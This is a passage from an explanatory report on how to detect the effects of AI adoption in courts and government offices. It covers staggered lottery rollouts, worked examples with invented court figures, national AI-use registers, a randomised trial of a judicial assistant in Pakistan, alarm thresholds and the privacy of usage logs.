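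Random start dates don't prevent negative weights, though. If two offices had the same growing effects as countries E and L in the earlier example, the two-way fixed effects coefficient would still be −0.5, whichever office the lottery put first. Athey and Imbens rule this out only by also assuming that current exposure matters and how long it has lasted doesn't, an assumption they call very strong. It is safer to compare offices that have started with those still waiting, separately for each year.

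Such a lottery could measure institution-level outcomes, such as how many benefit decisions are overturned on appeal or how long claimants wait. But it would miss changes that affect every office, for example if the ministry cut its appeals staff nationwide because it trusted the software.

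## What should be recorded now to detect AI's effects later?

The designs in the previous section depend on records that somebody happened to keep, such as when 3G reached each region. Courts, benefit offices and police forces are adopting AI now, and if nobody writes down where and when, researchers won't be able to reconstruct it later. A monitoring system needs at least four things:

1. A dated register of which office began using which system, in which version, for what share of its cases, and when it stopped. It should also give the reason for the start date. An office that adopted AI because its backlog was exploding looks the same in the data as one whose turn had come, but only the second is a good basis for comparison.
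2. Outcomes from several years before the start, so that researchers can see whether early adopters were already on a different path.
3. Repeated measurement by an unchanged method. If the method has to change, the agency should use the old and new ones side by side for a year, to show how much of any jump comes from the change itself.
4. An archived copy of every release of every register and index, because publishers revise them.

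The US federal government's inventory of its AI uses illustrates the last two points. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 total at about 2,133, which would make the rise 69 percent. The two totals may come from different releases, but nobody can check without dated copies. Some of the growth also reflects changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that reporting had changed and actual use was much the same.

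### Deciding who goes first

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) points out that officials can usually control who gets a digital tool and when. It suggests randomising access, the date of access, or encouragement to use a tool that everyone already has.

A lottery that decides when each office gets the tool is often the easiest to defend, because every office gets it eventually. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) explains that random timing is a stronger assumption than parallel trends, but that a government can make it true by design and that it allows more precise estimates.

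Alternatively, an agency can publish a rule that determines where it uses AI. If a benefits agency lets software screen only claims above €10,000, researchers can compare claims just above the line with claims just below it, which should otherwise be similar. This works with thousands of claims but badly with 60 courts, because only a handful would be near any cut-off. If the courts with the worst backlogs get the tool first, a before-and-after comparison will make it look better than it is, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one. The agency should apply the rule to figures from before the announcement, or managers could adjust their numbers to qualify.

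### Sixty courts in three waves

Suppose a ministry draws lots to split 60 courts into three waves of 20, which start using an AI drafting assistant in January 2028, 2029 and 2030. Equal waves are a reasonable default, since *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) finds that a constant growth rate in the treated share is close to the most precise design. The ministry records the average number of days to a decision, appeals, overturned decisions and litigants' trust in the court, starting in 2027 at the latest. These are invented figures for the first outcome:

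| Year | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Courts still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 200 | 204 | 196 | 60 |
| 2028 | 180 | 202 | 194 | 40 |
| 2029 | 170 | 184 | 192 | 20 |
| 2030 | 165 | 175 | 178 | 0 |

The comparisons are:

- In 2028, wave 1 fell by 20 days and the waiting courts by 2, so the first-year effect is −18 days.
- By 2029, wave 1 had fallen by 30 days since 2027 and wave 3 by 4, so the second-year effect is −26 days.
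- Between 2028 and 2029, wave 2 fell by 18 days and wave 3 by 2, which gives another first-year effect of −16 days.

By 2030 every court has the tool, so, as with countries E and L earlier, the ministry cannot estimate third-year effects, including any harm that takes three years to appear, such as junior judges forgetting how to draft. Comparing wave 1 with wave 3 in 2030 shows only what two extra years of use add. Delaying wave 3 until 2032 would let the ministry estimate third- and fourth-year effects, but 20 courts would have to wait two more years for a tool that may be useful. The ministry could not detect an effect that all 60 courts share under any schedule.

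The baseline also makes the study more precise. If courts' averages differ with an SD of 40 days, comparing 20 courts with 40 others can detect an effect of about 31 days. If a court's averages in neighbouring years correlate at 0.8, adjusting for its 2027 average lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 18 days. For an outcome that varies more from year to year, with a correlation of 0.3, subtracting the whole baseline (as a difference-in-differences does) would make the smallest detectable effect about 18 percent larger than ignoring the baseline would. If the timing is random, researchers can subtract only the share of the baseline that improves precision.

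### Outcomes close to the mechanism

A drafting assistant used in 20 courts won't visibly change a national democracy score, even if it does real damage, but it could change how long cases take or how often higher courts overturn decisions. Every such outcome needs a theory linking it to the quality of institutions, because each can improve for bad reasons.

| Outcome | Why it matters for institutions | How it can mislead |
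|---|---|---|
| Processing time | Long delays deny justice to people who can't wait | Officials may rush, or the queue may move to the next stage |
| Appeals | People contest decisions that seem wrong | They may stop appealing because they can't tell why they lost |
| Successful legal challenges | Courts can still overrule the state | Judges may start deferring to the software |
| Press restrictions | Surveillance helps officials find journalists' sources | Frightened editors may publish nothing worth banning |
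| Trust surveys | People accept rulings and election results from bodies they trust | Censorship can hide failures and raise trust |

*AI and Judicial Productivity* compares 62 Brazilian court clerks working with and without an AI tool in mid-2025. It raises the problem in the first row, because faster clerks reduce a backlog only if the bottleneck doesn't move to another stage.

Appeal figures are particularly easy to misread. Suppose that before AI, 1,000 benefit decisions lead to 100 appeals, of which 30 succeed. With AI, the same number of decisions leads to 60 appeals, of which 24 succeed. Overturned decisions have fallen from 30 to 24 per 1,000, but the success rate of appeals has risen from 30 to 40 percent. The software may have made fewer mistakes, or it may have made more and discouraged people from contesting them. To find out, independent reviewers could re-examine a random sample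 of decisions from every office, without knowing which ones used AI.

The Carnegie Endowment has proposed a way to choose what to measure. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 86 articles and reports on generative AI's harms to the information environment. Just over a third feared that it would undermine democratic decision-making, but only nine claimed to measure any impact, all in one-off lab experiments. Lai and colleagues ask four questions of any proposed study:

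- Can it reliably detect AI-generated content?
- What is the baseline?
- Is the system fairly controlled, like a court or hospital, or sprawling, like a democracy?
- What else affects the system, and how will the study account for it?

These are good questions, and the third is a strong argument for starting with courts. Lai and colleagues suggest that courts could ask everyone involved in a case whether they used generative AI. That would work for routine paperwork, but someone who submits a fabricated video won't admit to using AI. Because the paper is a guide to designing studies, it also leaves open who should collect the data and what result should cause concern.

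### A trial with 1,559 judges

Pakistan's judiciary has already run something close to the three-wave plan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomised 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT, an assistant that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second, of 180, received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law. The third, of 182, took the general course without JudgeGPT.

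Court records exist only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who got the tool and its training in March 2024. They estimate that a district with the median share, about 20 percent, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly.

The gain looks too large to come from the tool alone. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3 percent and the others didn't change, that fifth must have resolved about 32 percent more cases. But judges with the targeted training logged in only about 60 times in 40 weeks. A district's share probably also depended on how many of its judges had volunteered, which the lottery didn't decide. Districts with keen judges may have been improving anyway, although Mehmood and colleagues found that districts were balanced before the trial.

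The trial also has two lessons for anyone planning a rollout. Its first control group was due to get JudgeGPT in September 2024, so it could serve as a comparison for only about six months. In the final control group, which had no access to JudgeGPT, 55 percent said they used generative AI frequently. The trial therefore measures what JudgeGPT added to the chatbots judges were already using. A register of official systems would miss that use, so monitoring should include a regular anonymous survey of staff.

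Mehmood and colleagues can't yet say whether higher courts reverse more of these decisions, because any increase may take several years to show up. An Indian project should add evidence on some of these questions. According to J-PAL's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity*, researchers randomised 80 courtrooms in Odisha in a pilot of software that automates court documentation, and they plan a statewide trial. They will measure adjournments, cases resolved and the quality of judgments.

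### What current programmes could detect

The US inventory comes closest to a dated register. The Office of Management and Budget, which runs it, asks when each use began (*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, 2025). But the inventory has one date field for either the pilot or full operation, and none for the end date. Agencies must give each use a permanent ID, but they may delete the IDs from the public version, so outsiders can't reliably follow a system from one year to the next. The inventory also excludes the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, where many surveillance systems are likely to be. Researchers could use it to date a change in one agency's service, but it would be little help in studying AI and political control.

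The United Kingdom made its register of algorithmic tools mandatory for central government in 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 published records. The register covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), so an assistant that drafts letters might not qualify. Australia's central register has no version history. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that fills this gap by archiving each version of agencies' AI statements. The project probably costs little, and other countries could copy it.

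The European Union will have a database of AI systems in sensitive areas, including those that providers judge not to be high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The main duties for such systems start on 2 December 2027. Older systems are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system that a welfare office started using in 2026 might therefore first appear in the database in 2030. A researcher who took registration as the start date would mistake late registrations for a surge in adoption and include years when AI was already in use in the pre-AI baseline.

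International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes a source of outcome data: monthly reports on events that affect democracy in 173 countries, starting in August 2022. Analysts rate each event's impact on a five-point scale and link to their sources. Monthly dates are a big improvement on annual scores because a researcher can check whether press restrictions came before or after a camera rollout. The data can't show what caused the restrictions, and they cover only a few months before ChatGPT's release, which is a very short baseline.

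Some researchers are piloting indices of how vulnerable each country's democracy is to AI, based on conditions such as inequality, polarization and weak state capacity. These scores are forecasts, so they can't detect an effect that has already happened. They also depend on how the compilers combine the conditions. Suppose one country scores 80 on four conditions and 20 on the fifth, while another scores 66 on all five, with higher scores meaning safer. The first country ranks as safer on an ordinary average (68 to 66) but less safe on a geometric average (about 61 to 66), which a single low score pulls down more. A fair test would save today's scores and check in 2030 whether they predict democratic decline better than the same conditions did before AI spread.

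### Registration and warning thresholds

Researchers and agencies should publish their outcomes, comparisons and alarm levels before the data arrive. The Pakistani trial, for example, was first registered on 28 January 2024, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), and the registry logs later changes. The May 2024 summary listed work satisfaction, case disposal and the quality of rulings as planned outcomes. The November version replaced the first two with AI usage and perceived usefulness, but case disposal returned as a main result in the 2026 paper. Mehmood and colleagues explain that court records became available only after registration, and they list their departures from the plan. Because the log is public, readers can see that case disposal was an early aim, which makes its return less suspicious than a new outcome would be.

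Monitoring also needs a rule for when to investigate. In an invented example, three of 60 courts have a problem with their AI tool that raises the rate of overturned decisions by two SDs of its normal quarterly variation:

| Alarm goes off at | False alarms per quarter (57 sound courts) | Problem courts flagged per quarter (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 SDs above normal | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 SDs above normal | 0.1 | 0.5 |

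The better threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. Suppose missing a problem court for a quarter costs €200,000. If an alarm leads to a €10,000 review of files, the lower threshold costs about €328,000 a quarter in total and the higher one about €510,000. If an alarm leads to suspending the tool at a cost of €300,000, the lower threshold costs about €1.14 million and the higher one about €670,000. A sensible agency would use both, reviewing files at 2 SDs and suspending the tool at 3 SDs or when the review finds real errors.

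This is also a reason not to wait for statistical proof. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, warns that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. But false alarms waste money, and officials who have investigated several jumps caused by reporting changes, like NASA's, may ignore the next jump.

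### Usage data and privacy

Knowing who used AI for what would help explain AI's effects, but this information is sensitive. Lai and colleagues give the example of patients who diagnose themselves with chatbots. Studying the harm would require AI companies and health services to link people's conversations to their medical records.

Assigning access to offices by lottery avoids much of this problem. Researchers can estimate the effect of access by using the list of winners and each office's outcomes, without knowing what anyone typed. They need logs only to find out why the effect occurred. In a study in Pakistan, judges gave informed consent and two ethics boards approved the work. The logs suggested that targeted training moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check.

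Even office totals can reveal one person's use. In a court with two judges, either one can subtract their own use from the published total to find the other's. Merging small courts solves this, but the agency should merge only courts from the same wave, or the start dates become useless.

Logs also carry a political risk, because a government that can read them could learn which judges are researching how to rule against it. An independent body such as a university should therefore hold the logs, classify the prompts by task and delete the text. Otherwise judges may keep their most sensitive questions out of the official tool, and the logs will leave out the uses that matter most for judicial independence.
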